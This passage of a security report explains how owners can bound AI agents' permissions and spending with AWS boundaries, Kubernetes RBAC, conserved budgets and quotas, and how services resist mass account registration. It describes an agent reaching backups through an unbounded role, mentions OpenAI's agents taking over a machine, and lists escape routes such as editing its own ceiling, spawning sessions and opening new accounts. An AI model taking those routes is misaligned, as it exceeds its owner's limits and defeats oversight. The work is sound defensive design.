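In the ordinary case, which AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* describes, the role's effective permissions are:

P = (I ∩ B ∩ O ∩ S) − D

If a role has no boundary, or nobody supplies a session policy, that term imposes no limit. Suppose the pottery owner's cloud account is at AWS and the page designer works in a session of the agent's role:

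| Request | Identity policy | Boundary | Organisation policy | Session policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a photograph | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allowed |
| Delete a photograph | Allows | Allows | Allows | Omits | Refused |
| Create a user | Allows | Omits | Allows | Allows | Refused |
| Start a machine outside Europe | Allows | Allows | Denies | Allows | Refused |

Session policies suit short-lived subagents because the software that launches them can request a different policy for each task. But AWS doesn't require a session policy, and a subagent launched without one gets everything the agent's role allows. The agent therefore must not be able to alter the software that makes the request.

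### Letting the agent create roles

The owner writes a policy called ShopCeiling and attaches it to the agent's role as a permissions boundary. It allows the agent to use the shop's storage, machines and database. It also allows the agent to create roles, on one condition:

```
"Effect": "Allow",
"Action": "iam:CreateRole",
"Condition": { "StringEquals": {
  "iam:PermissionsBoundary":
    "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:policy/ShopCeiling" } }
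```

ShopCeiling must also prevent the agent from lifting its limits, so it denies the agent permission to remove or replace the boundary on any role. It also denies changes to ShopCeiling itself, including adding a new version of the policy or switching to one of the several older versions that AWS keeps.

The agent now tries to create a role for the picture resizer, with a policy that allows every AWS action. AWS refuses to create the role unless the agent attaches the boundary. With the boundary attached, the resizer can do only what ShopCeiling allows, even though its own policy allows everything.

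The condition has to be inside the boundary. If the owner put it only in the agent's identity policy, it would restrict the agent but not the resizer. The agent writes the resizer's identity policy, so it could let the resizer create roles without any condition, and the resizer could then create a role with no ceiling. With the condition inside ShopCeiling, every role that the resizer creates must carry ShopCeiling, and so must every role that those roles create. If ShopCeiling allows only actions in L, the set the owner is willing to allow, then all of these roles stay within L. The owner could also leave role creation out of the boundary for new roles, so that the roles the agent creates could not create others.

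This is a weaker rule than attenuation, because AWS compares the new role with the ceiling and not with its creator's permissions. In AWS's example, an administrator called María lets an employee, Zhang, create users. Zhang cannot access the company's stored files, but he can create a user who can. AWS acknowledges in its documentation that María is in effect trusting Zhang with those files. The pottery owner should therefore treat everything in ShopCeiling as within her agent's authority, even if she has given the agent's own role far fewer permissions.

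An AWS permissions boundary can be at most 6,144 characters, which may be too short for a person or agent with many duties. AWS therefore advises companies to put boundaries on the roles that developers create and to restrict the developers themselves with organisation policies and identity policies. A single boundary should be enough for a small shop.

### Permissions attached to resources

The formula has exceptions. A storage folder or a stored password can have its own policy, which AWS calls a resource-based policy, stating who may use it. Within one account, such a policy can grant access that the boundary omits. It depends on whom the policy names, as AWS (2025) sets out in its description of how it evaluates requests:

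| Whom the resource's policy names | Does leaving the action out of the boundary block it? |
|---|---|
| A role | Yes |
| One session of a role, or of a federated user | No |
| A user | No |
| Everyone, with a condition that picks out one role | No |

An explicit denial in the boundary blocks the request in all these cases. In AWS's example, a user's boundary doesn't mention secrets but explicitly denies writing to the company's logs. He can read a stored secret if the secret's policy names him, but he can't write to the logs even if their policy names him.

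The pottery owner should therefore have ShopCeiling explicitly deny access to the backups. She should also be careful about letting the agent edit resource-based policies, since it could then name its own session in one. A resource-based policy cannot override an organisation policy, because AWS checks the organisation policy first and blocks any action it omits.

### Attaching an existing role to a machine

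Even an explicit denial in ShopCeiling wouldn't have kept the pottery agent away from the backups. The agent started a machine under an existing identity that has no boundary, and the requests for the backups came from that identity.

Attaching a role to a machine delegates the role's permissions. AWS advises administrators not to let a user pass a role with more permissions than they want the user to have.

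The PassRole permission governs this step, and an administrator can limit which roles it covers and which services can receive them. In the pottery shop, the agent might be allowed to create only roles whose names begin with "shop-". It could pass only those roles, and only to machines. The role that reads the backups doesn't have a "shop-" name, so AWS would refuse to let the agent attach it.

Names work for this because nobody can rename an AWS role after creating it. AWS warns that restricting PassRole by tags, which are labels that administrators attach to roles, is unreliable. Using a wildcard instead of role names is worse. It lets the agent pass any role in the account to a machine, according to AWS's *Grant permissions to attach an IAM role to an instance*. The owner also has to make sure nobody later gives a powerful role a name beginning with "shop-".

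### Other ways to gain permissions

Passing a role is one of many ways in which a cloud identity can end up with more than its administrator intended. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *TAC*, reviewed more than 14,000 AWS operations for steps by which permissions can move from one identity to another. They grouped these steps into 219 templates, each covering the operations that connect one type of identity to another, and sorted the templates into five classes. AWS's rules suggest a different control for each class:

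| Class | What happens | Templates | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | An identity asks AWS for more permissions | 15 | A boundary on that identity |
| Delegation | An identity gets a service to grant permissions to another identity | 149 | Limits on passing roles; a boundary on the service's role |
| Inheritance | An identity joins a group, for example, and gets its permissions | 6 | A boundary on that identity |
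| Code execution | An identity changes a program that runs under a stronger role | 42 | No right to change that program |
| Credential takeover | An identity creates or resets somebody else's credential | 7 | No rights over other people's credentials |

Delegation makes up about two-thirds of the templates, though the counts don't measure how often each mistake occurs. A boundary on the agent's own role does little against the last two classes, because the agent ends up acting as another identity, which the boundary doesn't cover.

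This can happen even in AWS's example. Zhang may reset passwords and create access keys for any user except María, so that he can help colleagues who can't sign in. If the company had a second administrator, the policy as written would let him create a key for that administrator's account, and the key would have that account's permissions.

Software exists to find such mistakes, but Hu and colleagues examined four approaches and judged that none fully covered even one class of mistake. They were promoting their own detector, so someone else should check the comparison. The danger is well established. Hu and colleagues trace the 2019 Capital One breach, which exposed more than 100 million customer records, to a machine whose role could assume a second role with access to stored files.

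### Kubernetes and Google Cloud

Kubernetes comes closer to attenuation. According to Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization*, a user can create or change a role only if she already has every permission in it, over at least as much of the cluster. For example, a user who can't list the cluster's stored secrets can't create a role that allows it. The same test applies when she assigns a role to somebody. An administrator can waive the two tests by granting the `escalate` and `bind` permissions.

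A drawback of the rule is that an agent setting up a backup job on Kubernetes must be able to read the backups itself or hold one of the waivers, whereas on AWS it could create a role for the job without having that access. Kubernetes compares permissions when somebody creates or changes a role, so if an administrator later takes permissions away from the agent, the roles it has already created keep theirs. AWS checks the boundary at every request, so the owner can tighten every role that carries ShopCeiling by editing one policy.

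An agent on Kubernetes can also gain permissions by starting a program. Clusters are usually divided into namespaces, and anyone who can start a pod in a namespace can run it under any service account there. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* says that this implicitly grants the permissions of all those accounts, and that "boundaries within a namespace should be considered weak". For example, the standard `edit` role can't view or change roles, but it can start pods, so its holder can act as the namespace's strongest service account. AWS administrators can restrict the equivalent step through PassRole. On Kubernetes, the usual remedy is to keep stronger service accounts in a namespace where the agent can't start pods.

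Google Cloud takes a third approach. An administrator can attach a condition to an agent's right to grant roles, so that it can grant only the roles on a list. The agent doesn't need to hold those roles itself. But the condition checks only which role the agent grants, not which permissions the role contains. If the list includes a custom role, the administrator has to keep the agent from editing that role, or the agent could add permissions to it and then grant it.

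### Excess permissions in practice

Ceilings would matter less if administrators gave each role only the permissions it needed. Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026), in *Permissions on the Loose*, measured how far developers fall short of this. They used software to analyze the code of 789 open-source applications built for AWS Lambda, a service that runs small programs called functions on request. The software identified the permissions the code needed and compared them with those the developers had specified.

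Nearly half the applications (47.7%) had permissions they didn't need. The average application had about 419 permissions and used fewer than two. Much of that gap comes from wildcards, since a single wildcard for Amazon's storage service grants 106 actions. More worryingly, 18.8% of the applications had unnecessary permissions that can be used to gain more, such as permission to pass or assume roles.

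These were public code repositories, some of which may never have run in a live account, and none of the figures concern AI agents. The analysis could also count a permission as unnecessary because the software missed the code that uses it. But the gap is so large that these limitations are unlikely to change the direction of the result.

The study also offers some support for letting agents create roles. Yeboah-Duako and Datta's ratio of excess was about 96 where all of an application's functions shared one policy, and 3.6 where each function had its own. In one task-list application, five functions shared six permissions, though each function needed only one. An agent that can give every program its own role could avoid granting these extra permissions, and a ceiling would limit the damage if the agent wrote some of those roles carelessly.

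In its April 2026 guidance on agents, AWS assumes that an agent may use any permission it has, whatever its task. The danger is greatest when a developer lets a coding agent use her administrator role, because that role depends on a person to judge what is safe to delete. AWS recommends separate, narrower roles for agents, each with a permissions boundary. A boundary on the developer's own role would restrict her as much as the agent.

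AWS can tell an agent's requests from its user's only when they come through AWS's own servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that many agents use to connect to tools. These servers label the requests they pass on, so a policy can deny deletions that carry the label and still allow the developer to delete things herself. But a coding agent can usually run commands directly as well, and those requests carry no label. The boundary still applies to them because it depends on the role, regardless of how the request was sent.

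### When a ceiling holds

A permissions boundary limits roles within an AWS account but has no effect on the pottery shop's account at the hosting company. Kubernetes' rules likewise have no effect outside the cluster. Zhou and Zhang (2026) make the general point in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent research, that a valid permission at one boundary doesn't establish permission at the next. A ceiling needs a single administrative domain, in which one system checks every request against the same rules.

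Within that domain, the ceiling has to cover every way of creating an identity. Agents often deploy software through CloudFormation, an AWS service that reads a template and creates whatever the template lists. CloudFormation can work under its own role, and if that role had no boundary, an agent could use the service to create what the agent couldn't create directly. AWS's *Creating a permissions boundary* includes a template that gives this role full administrator rights but attaches the developers' boundary to it, so the service can do only what the boundary allows. An owner would also have to check other services that act for the agent, which would be a lot of work given the 149 templates in the delegation class.

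The agent must also be unable to change the policy. AWS (2025) went furthest here with temporary delegation, launched that November for software companies that install products in their customers' accounts. The customer reviews the company's request, including any boundary, and if she approves it, the company gets temporary credentials. These expire automatically, according to AWS's *IAM temporary delegation*, but the company may have created a role that it needs for longer. That role carries a boundary that the company registered with AWS beforehand and that nobody can edit. To change the limits, the company has to register a new boundary and send the customer another request, according to AWS's *Understanding permissions*. But every customer gets the same boundary, so a small shop can't ask for a tighter one.

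The pottery owner has no such arrangement, because she needs to be able to edit ShopCeiling herself. If her coding agent runs on her laptop under her login, it may be able to read the administrator credentials she uses for this. If the agent used them to change ShopCeiling, AWS would treat the change as hers, and the restrictions on the agent's role wouldn't apply.

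## Quotas and budgets shared across a tree of agents

ShopCeiling limits what each role may do, but not how many roles the agent creates or how much they spend together. An agent that stays within every permission could still start 50 machines. To limit the total, the owner needs a rule that counts everything her agent has launched.

A limit on each agent doesn't do this, because the number of agents can grow quickly. If each agent launches b others, down to depth d, the tree contains

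1 + b + b² + … + b^d = (b^(d+1) − 1)/(b − 1)

agents, including the first. With b = 5 and d = 3, that makes 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 agents. If each may spend $10, the tree may spend $1,560. One more layer would raise this to 781 agents and $7,810, although no agent's limit has changed.

### Deducting a subagent's budget from its parent's

In a conserved budget, whatever a subagent receives comes out of its parent's allowance. An agent with $10 that gives a subagent $4 has $6 left for itself and any other subagents. If the tree of 156 agents shared one $10 budget equally, each would get about six cents. A conserved budget also discourages large trees, because an agent that has run out of money can't fund another subagent.

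*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves by induction that a tree of agents stays within its initial budget if every agent follows one rule. The amount an agent spends itself, plus the budgets of its subagents, must not exceed its own budget.

1. An agent with no subagents spends only c, so T ≤ B.
2. For any other agent, T equals c plus the totals of its subagents. If each of those totals is within its own budget, T is at most c plus the subagents' budgets, which the rule keeps within B.
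3. Working upwards from the last layer, the result reaches the first agent.

The rule has to include the parent's own spending. If it only required the subagents' budgets to add up to no more than B, the parent could still spend B itself. With $200 at the top and three layers below, each of the four layers could spend $200, for a total of $800.

A program outside the agents has to record each transfer and refuse any that the parent can't cover. If the agents kept these records themselves, a careless or dishonest one could promise the same dollar to two subagents.

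### Processes, storage and gas

Operating systems had this problem long before AI agents. A fork bomb is a program that does nothing but start copies of itself, each of which does the same, until the computer can't start any other program. Limiting the memory of each copy doesn't help, because each one uses very little.

Linux deals with fork bombs by putting processes (running programs) into control groups, which can contain further groups. The Linux kernel documentation's *Process Number Controller* gives an example in which a parent group may hold two processes and a group inside it has no limit of its own. When a program in the inner group tries to start a third process, Linux refuses, because it applies the strictest limit set on any group containing the program. If an administrator lowers the limit below the number of processes already running, Linux blocks new ones but leaves the existing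 ones alone, so lowering the limit after a fork bomb has started stops it from growing but doesn't end it.

According to *cgroup v2* in the Linux kernel documentation, an administrator can hand part of this tree to another user, who may divide it into further groups. The administrator can withhold the right to change the limits on that part, and the user can't escape them by moving processes elsewhere. An administrator can also cap the depth of the tree or the number of groups in it.

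The same documentation distinguishes limits from allocations. The limits of the inner groups can add up to more than the parent has, because Linux also checks the parent's limit whenever a program requests more. Each allocation reserves its share exclusively, so together they can't exceed what the parent has. Both methods control the total, but limits require something that checks every request, as the operating system's core, the kernel, does on a single computer.

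KeyKOS, an operating system that began running commercial work in 1983, had similar controls for storage and processor time. A program got storage from a space bank and could create further banks beneath its own. Norm Hardy, one of the system's designers, writes in *KeyKOS Architecture* (1985) that it is as if the lower bank bought its storage from the one above. A single request could reclaim all the storage ever obtained from a bank, so nobody had to find each piece. KeyKOS also counted processor time with a chain of meters. When a meter reached zero, the program stopped and another program decided whether to add more time. An agent that runs out of money could pause in the same way while its owner decides whether the task is worth more.

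Jonathan Shapiro, who designed a successor to KeyKOS, doubted that most programs should have quotas. In *Re: Approaches to storage allocation* (2005), he wrote, "Either you know what the space requirement is or quotas are stupid." He recommended reserving storage for the few programs that must keep working and giving every other program an unlimited bank beneath a limited one. If a program misbehaves, the user destroys its bank and gets the storage back.

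His argument has some force for agents, because nobody knows in advance how many tokens a difficult bug will take to fix. (A token here is a fragment of text, the unit in which AI companies measure and charge for a model's work.) But destroying a bank recovers its storage, whereas stopping an agent doesn't recover the money it has spent, so it is much safer to deal with runaway storage after the fact than with runaway spending.

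Ethereum, a network of computers that runs small programs called contracts, charges for computation in units called gas. Whoever starts a transaction supplies a fixed amount, and a contract that calls another passes on part of what it has left. A rule proposed in *EIP-150* (Buterin, 2016) lets a contract pass on at most 63/64 of its remaining gas, so it keeps at least 1/64. If a contract has 64,000 units left after paying for the call, it can pass on 63,000. The next contract can pass on about 62,000, ignoring the price of its own call.

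Ethereum previously allowed about 1,024 nested calls. An attacker could start near that limit to make another contract's next call fail at an awkward moment. With the 1/64 rule, gas runs low before calls reach the old limit, and Buterin estimated a practical maximum of about 340 nested calls. A later design note, *Proposals to adjust memory gas costs*, describes the rule as reasonably effective but needlessly complicated, and says it burdens ordinary users too much and attackers too little.

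The same 2016 proposal responded to attacks that gas had failed to prevent. Without exceeding any gas budget, attackers had flooded the network with operations that used little gas but were slow because they required reading from disk. Buterin proposed raising the gas charged for such operations, for example from 40 units to 700 for calling a contract. A budget limits only what it measures, and only as well as the charge for each operation reflects the resources it uses. An agent's token budget doesn't measure how many e-mails it sends or how many machines it rents.

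### What agent tools limit

Agent tools mostly limit the shape of the tree and the number of agents running at once. Three widely used tools differ considerably.

Claude Code lets subagents nest three layers deep by default and allows 20 to run at once in a session. The limit of 20 covers the whole tree, but Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* states that there is no limit on the total launched during a session. A session that kept 20 subagents running, each for five minutes, could run 1,920 in eight hours. The concurrency limit doesn't apply in sessions that use a setting called ultracode. A finished subagent that is resumed counts toward the limit, but it can start even when the limit has been reached.

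A developer can cap the number of turns a Claude Code subagent takes, but the main agent can resume the subagent after it reaches the cap. The shared budget is the user's usage limit, which counts requests from every subagent as well as the main conversation. That limit covers only the use of Claude, so a machine that a subagent rents doesn't count towards it.

OpenAI's *Subagents* describes a cap on the number of open agents in Codex, a cap on depth, and a time limit for each worker in certain batch jobs. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI set the defaults to six open agents and a depth of one, so a subagent couldn't launch others unless the user changed the setting. In June, *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (2026) described a new mode in which Codex may launch subagents without being asked, whenever it judges that they would help. This makes the caps on depth and number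 more important, and they still apply in that mode.

OpenClaw's defaults are looser. Its *Nested sub-agents and authentication* gives a depth of five and up to five active subagents for each agent. By the formula above, those limits permit a tree of 3,906 agents. A third setting allows eight to run at once, but OpenClaw's documentation describes it in two ways. One description calls it global, which would limit the whole tree to eight running agents. The other says it applies separately to each agent that launches others. It would then add no restriction beyond the default limit of five, and all 3,906 could be active together. A user who cares about the total would need to test which description fits her version.

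| Tool | Limit | Default or setting | Does it limit the whole tree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Depth | 3 layers | No, since each layer can be wide |
| Claude Code | Subagents running at once | 20 per session | Yes, with exceptions |
| Claude Code | Turns | Optional, per subagent | No |
| Claude Code | Usage | Depends on the user's plan | Yes, for use of Claude |
| Codex | Depth | 1 layer | No, since the layer can be wide |
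| Codex | Open agents | 6 | Yes, at any one time |
| Codex | Running time | Optional, per worker in batch jobs | No |
| OpenClaw | Depth | 5 layers | No, unless the width is limited too |
| OpenClaw | Active subagents | 5 per agent | Only together with the depth limit |
| OpenClaw | Agents running at once | 8 | Depends on which description is right |
| OpenClaw | Running time | 900 seconds per run in the documented example | No |

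Limits of this kind also work only if the agent launches subagents in the approved way. Claude Code counts subagents per session, so an agent that can run commands might start a second session with its own allowance of 20. If both sessions used the same account, they would still share its usage limit, which is a good reason to put the firmest limit on the account.

### Research on budgets for agent trees

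*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) reports that an earlier paper, Token Budgets, catalogues 63 budget overruns in production. This count doesn't show how common overruns are, because it leaves out the systems that stayed within budget.

One cause of overspending is that a program can copy the balance, so two subagents may both read that $50 remains and both spend it. Token Budgets represents the allowance as an object in the Rust programming language that a program can hand over but not duplicate. The compiler, which translates the program before it runs, rejects code that spends an allowance after handing it over. This works within a single program but doesn't extend to agents on different computers.

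Several other designs pass budgets down the tree:

- In *L3M* (2026), a parent lends a subagent "fuel" from its own supply. The system refuses a loan the parent can't cover and returns the loan when the subagent retires. The proved bound covers only one batch of loans at a time.
- *AESP* (2026) reserves a subagent's limits from its parent's remaining budget and also charges the subagent's spending there. A person has to sign for every new subagent. That is a strong safeguard for a handful, but the pottery owner would have to sign 155 times for the tree above.
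- *Bounded Agents* (2026) sets six ceilings, including the depth of delegation, computing cost and the number of irreversible effects. They can only decrease from one agent to the next. Siblings could still exceed a ceiling together unless the system also keeps one running total for all of them.

Tokens in the Agent Identity Protocol carry a spending limit in dollars that can only fall as agents pass them on. Zhu and Wang point out that this limit applies to each token separately and doesn't track a shared balance. The pottery agent's three subagents could therefore overspend together even if their tokens were properly narrowed.

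*Agent Contracts* (2026) also tries to reduce the waste in fixed allowances. Its method holds back a reserve, typically 10–15% of the budget, and puts finished agents' unspent budget into a shared pool. With a $200 budget and a 10% reserve, three subagents would get $60 each. If the page designer finished after spending $25, its remaining $35 would join the $20 reserve, leaving $55 for any agent that needed it.

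Zhu and Wang report that the system never violated its allocation rule in a test with three agents and 50 topics. But it checks spending between actions, so a single expensive call can exceed the budget before the next check. To prevent this, it would have to reserve each call's highest possible price in advance, which would leave part of the budget unused whenever a call cost less.

### Counting across many machines

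When agents run on different machines, a central counter usually learns of their spending after some delay. Suppose n workers each spend at rate r and the counter runs t behind. When it shows that they have reached the cap, they have already been spending for a further time t, so they overshoot by about

n × r × t

If one agent spends two cents a minute and the counter is an hour behind, the overshoot is $1.20. With 156 such agents it is about $187, which would bring total spending on a $200 budget to nearly double the limit. Any delay in stopping the agents adds to t.

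The owner could require every agent to get approval from the counter before spending. The counter must check the balance and deduct the amount in one step, or two agents could still claim the same money. Even then, an agent that loses contact with the counter has to stop or risk overspending.

Zhu and Wang show that this dilemma has no clever solution. Suppose the budget covers one more purchase and a network failure separates two agents. Neither can tell whether the other has already bought something. If both are allowed to buy, they can overspend, and a rule that allows only one to buy in effect assigns the money to that agent. To keep working through a failure, each agent therefore needs an exclusive allowance, deducted from the shared budget in advance. Databases have used this method, known as escrow, for decades.

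Deducting each agent's allowance from the shared budget in advance prevents overspending, however slowly the agents report, provided that each agent's own spending is checked immediately. But one agent can run out while others have money left. If 20 agents have $10 each and one needs $15, it must stop or wait for a transfer, even if the others will finish with $100 unspent.

Taking money back from an agent that has gone silent is also risky. Zhu and Wang give an example in which an owner authorises two payments and the coordinating agent gives one each to workers A and B:

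1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends its payment request, but the reply gets lost.
3. The coordinator decides that A has failed and gives its unused payment to B.
4. B makes a second payment.
5. A's original payment goes through.

Agents can make three payments when their owner authorised only two, even if every step looked reasonable to whoever took it. In Zhu and Wang's system, money for a request that may have gone through stays reserved until there is reliable evidence of what happened, and the passage of time doesn't count as evidence. If no evidence arrives, the system can write the money off, which wastes part of the budget but never lets the agents exceed it.

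They also handle trees whose branches rejoin, for example when two subagents hand their work to the same reviewer. If both pass on a reference to the same $20, the reviewer must not end up with $40, so their system tracks each piece of the budget separately from the flow of work.

Zhu and Wang proved that these rules hold and checked them on small models and on two processes that they deliberately crashed. They haven't tested the system in production. The proof assumes that every payment passes through a trusted gateway that enforces the rules, but an agent with a card number or an account that bills later can spend without going through it.

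### Cloud quotas

Cloud providers limit how many machines and other resources a customer can use. AWS sets most of these quotas for each account and region, and Google Cloud sets most of them for each project. If a project has a quota of 20 machines, every machine that an agent or any of its subagents starts there counts toward the quota.

An agent that can create projects can get a new quota with each one, so ten projects with a quota of 20 machines each allow 200 machines. Providers limit the number of accounts or projects a customer can have, and an administrator can refuse the agent permission to create more. Without such a rule, the agent can get around a quota on each project by creating more projects, just as it can get around a limit on each agent by creating subagents. If the agent signs up as a new customer, the organisation's quotas don't apply to the new account unless the provider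 links the accounts.

AWS's organisation policies can't fill this gap, because they don't track totals. An administrator could use one to forbid large machines in every account, for example, but not to limit the total number of small ones.

Quotas also limit resources rather than spending. The pottery owner's hypothetical provider refuses charges above $200, but a budget at AWS or Google Cloud has normally been an alert that leaves the machines running. Customers can connect the alert to a program that shuts the machines down, but billing data typically arrives hours after the use. A quota still helps, because it limits n in the overshoot formula. If machines cost $1 an hour and billing data is 12 hours old, the overshoot can reach about $240 with a quota of 20 machines and $2,400 with a quota of 200.

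### Several providers, and machines that outlive the task

Separate budgets at different companies also add up. If k providers each allow C dollars, the agent can spend kC. At Stripe's launch default of $100 a month per provider, 60 providers would allow $6,000 a month.

The pottery owner could divide the budget in advance, allowing $120 at the cloud provider and $80 at the hosting company. The total would stay within $200 even if the two companies never exchanged information, though money left over at one couldn't be spent at the other. Paying both from one prepaid card would let the money go wherever the shop needed it. But the hosting company bills at the end of the month, so the agent can run up a debt before the company charges the card. If the payment then fails, the owner may still owe the money.

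Spending can also exceed the cap after the agents have finished. Most limits in agent tools apply only while an agent is working, but a machine it rented goes on costing money afterward. At ten cents an hour, ten forgotten machines would cost about $730 a month, more than three times the owner's cap. OpenClaw's command to stop an agent also stops its descendants, but it doesn't shut down machines that any of them rented from a cloud provider.

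A conserved budget can cover the machines an agent starts if it treats each one as a continuing expense. When the agent starts a test machine, the system could deduct $4.80 for 48 hours and shut the machine down at the end unless somebody renews it. The shutdown has to run at the provider or in another program that keeps running after the agent stops, because a stopped agent can't act on a reminder in its own notes.

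The owner could also imitate the KeyKOS space bank by giving each task its own cloud project and deleting the project when the task ends. That would remove every forgotten test machine in the project at once, but it would also remove the shop's order database, so someone would first have to move anything the business still needs into a permanent project.

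## Limits on how many accounts one person or agent can register

Capping the machines in a cloud project does nothing about an agent that signs up again as a new customer, because the new account comes with its own quota. Let q be the quota on each account, c the cost of opening one, and B the money available for opening them. The total obtainable is then

q × B/c

Suppose a hosting company gives every new customer $5 of free computing, and an account costs 26 cents to open. With $100, an agent can open 384 accounts and collect $1,920 of computing. If the company cuts the free credit to $1, the agent still gets $384 of computing for its $100, and honest newcomers get a fifth of what they got before. To make the scheme unprofitable, the company has to raise the cost of opening an account above the value of the free credit, or stop one person from opening hundreds of accounts.

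On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that drew wide attention in January 2026, c was close to zero. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz, found 1.5 million registered agents but only 17,000 human owners, or about 88 agents per owner. The site didn't limit the rate of registration, so a short program could have added millions more. It also couldn't tell an agent from a person running a script. Wiz's Gal Nagli concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

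The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* describes these figures as evidence of heavy centralization. The average number of agents per owner can't show the degree of centralization, since it would be the same if a handful of owners had most of the agents. A cap of five agents per owner would have held the total to 85,000, but only if nobody opened a second owner account. To prevent that, the site would have needed some way to count people rather than accounts.

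### Why a service can't count strangers unaided

Registering many accounts to defeat a limit on each one is called a Sybil attack. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur asked whether computers on a network could prevent it without an outside authority to vouch for identities. In his model, participants know each other only through messages. Honest participants present one identity each, but dishonest ones may present many. Conditions are otherwise favourable, since every message arrives and everyone can use strong encryption.

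Two identities can then prove that they belong to different participants only by doing something that one participant couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard computing puzzles in the time it takes to solve one. Douceur proved four limits on this approach:

- **Unequal resources.** An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can present ρ identities. If an old phone has to be able to solve the puzzle, a server 1,000 times as powerful can pass as 1,000 phones.
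- **Timing.** If the tests don't all happen at once, the attacker can solve the puzzle for one identity, then use the same computer for the next, without end.
- **Vouching.** If any v accepted identities can vouch for a newcomer, an attacker that controls v of them can admit as many false ones as it likes.
- **Coordination.** If honest participants run their tests at different times, an attacker with the resources for one identity can show a different one to each group of v participants. With 10,000 participants and v = 10, it gets 1,000 identities.

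Douceur concludes that preventing a Sybil attack without an authority would require that participants have nearly equal resources, that all identities be tested at the same time, and that more participants vouch for each newcomer than there are faulty participants. He considers these conditions unrealistic in a large network. A service can instead rely on a trusted issuer that gives each participant one identity, or it can require something scarce for each account and accept that richer attackers will get more accounts. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* adds that only a trusted issuer could eliminate the attack completely, but the issuer would have to check for duplicates manually or in person, and also find and cancel stolen identities.

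Many systems rely implicitly on an issuer. For example, a service that allows one account per phone number relies on phone companies to keep numbers scarce. Douceur warns that a change made elsewhere for unrelated reasons can undermine such reliance. Phone companies began selling numbers in bulk to businesses, and these numbers are now a cheap source of accounts.

### Puzzles that separate people from machines

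A CAPTCHA sets a visitor a puzzle, such as reading distorted letters or picking out pictures. Solving one used to require a person's attention, which limited how many accounts a bot could register. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) reports that by 2024 AI systems could solve some of these puzzles, and bots could pass the rest to paid workers for a fraction of a cent each.

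In Open CaptchaWorld, a benchmark released in May 2025, people solved 93.3% of the puzzles and the best agent, which used OpenAI's o3, solved 40%. An agent with a 40% success rate has about a 92% chance of getting through at least once in five independent tries. Models have improved a great deal since o3, so 40% is probably too low for 2026.

Websites also look for unusual behaviour, such as many registrations that follow the same pattern. This can still work, as when Hugging Face rejected some of the OpenAI agents' requests as coming from bots. But Adler and colleagues expect agents to become harder to distinguish from people, so blocking more agents would also mean blocking more human visitors.

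A test that keeps agents out would defeat the purpose for companies that want agents as customers, such as the providers in Stripe's catalogue. These companies need to know how many accounts belong to the same person, which they can't learn from a puzzle.

### Phone numbers

*Mapping the online manipulation economy* reports that most online platforms confirm a new account by texting a code to a phone, and that vendors sell these codes in a thriving market. The study underlies the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks code prices for more than 500 social media and commercial platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) gives average prices for the year to July 2025. The last two columns show what $100 would buy at those prices if every code worked and each account came with $5 of free credit.

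| Country of the phone number | Average price of a code | Accounts for $100 | Free credit obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | 20 | $100 |
| Australia | $3.24 | 30 | $150 |
| United States | $0.26 | 384 | $1,920 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | 1,000 | $5,000 |
| Russia | $0.08 | 1,250 | $6,250 |

Prices also depend on the platform. Codes for Shopify, which hosts online shops, averaged 8 cents worldwide, while codes for WhatsApp averaged $1.02.

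Verification codes don't always work. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts succeeded with one large vendor and over 90% with another. If a buyer paid 26 cents for every attempt, including failed ones, an account would cost about $1.24 at the lower success rate and at most 29 cents at the higher one. Much of the difference comes from the type of number. Virtual numbers are cheap, but they often carry data that identifies them as virtual, and many platforms block them. Numbers on physical SIM cards look like any other customer's.

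A service can therefore raise its c several times over by refusing virtual numbers. Governments can raise it further, since the researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo ID. In April 2025 the UK passed a law against SIM farms, which hold thousands of cards to receive such codes, but the law had not taken effect when Cambridge published its figures. If a service accepts foreign numbers, an agent can still buy one at the cheapest country's price. Even Japan's price of $4.93 won't deter an agent from opening an account worth $50 to it.

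### Payment cards and identity checks

A payment card is usually harder to get than a text message, and the issuing bank has normally checked the customer's identity. But Adler and colleagues point out that people can get around card requirements with virtual cards, which let one customer present many card numbers. Card checks also exclude people who have no card. Stripe is better placed than a single provider to limit accounts, because it knows which customer is behind each payment token and could in principle count that customer's accounts across its whole catalogue.

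Cloud providers have a stronger reason to ask for identity documents, since a new customer can run up a large bill or launch an attack from a rented machine. The models tested in RepliBench struggled with such checks, but online checks have become less reliable. According to Adler and colleagues, AI tools can produce a realistic selfie of a person holding a driving licence, and criminals can buy photographs of real people holding their passports. A provider can pay to check licence details against official American records, but the service Adler and colleagues describe didn't let providers compare a customer's picture with the photograph on file.

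In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers, but it had not finalized the rule by mid-2025. The proposed rule wouldn't limit how many accounts each customer could hold, and the identity check wouldn't show whether a person or her agent had opened the account. The rule also wouldn't protect machines that genuine customers have already rented, such as the one OpenAI's agents took over at Modal.

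### Defences based on social graphs

Some systems check who knows whom. An attacker can create a million fake accounts and connect them all to one another, but it has to persuade real people to connect with them. If it gets only a few such links, the fake accounts form a cluster that is nearly disconnected from the rest of the network.

SybilGuard (2006) and SybilLimit (2008) guarantee an upper limit on how many fake identities a network accepts for each link between an attacker and an honest member. In a network with n honest members, that limit is about √n × log n under SybilGuard and about log n under SybilLimit, ignoring constant factors. For a million honest members, this is roughly 20,000 fake identities per link under SybilGuard and 20 under SybilLimit. An attacker with 100 links could still get about 2,000 accounts past SybilLimit.

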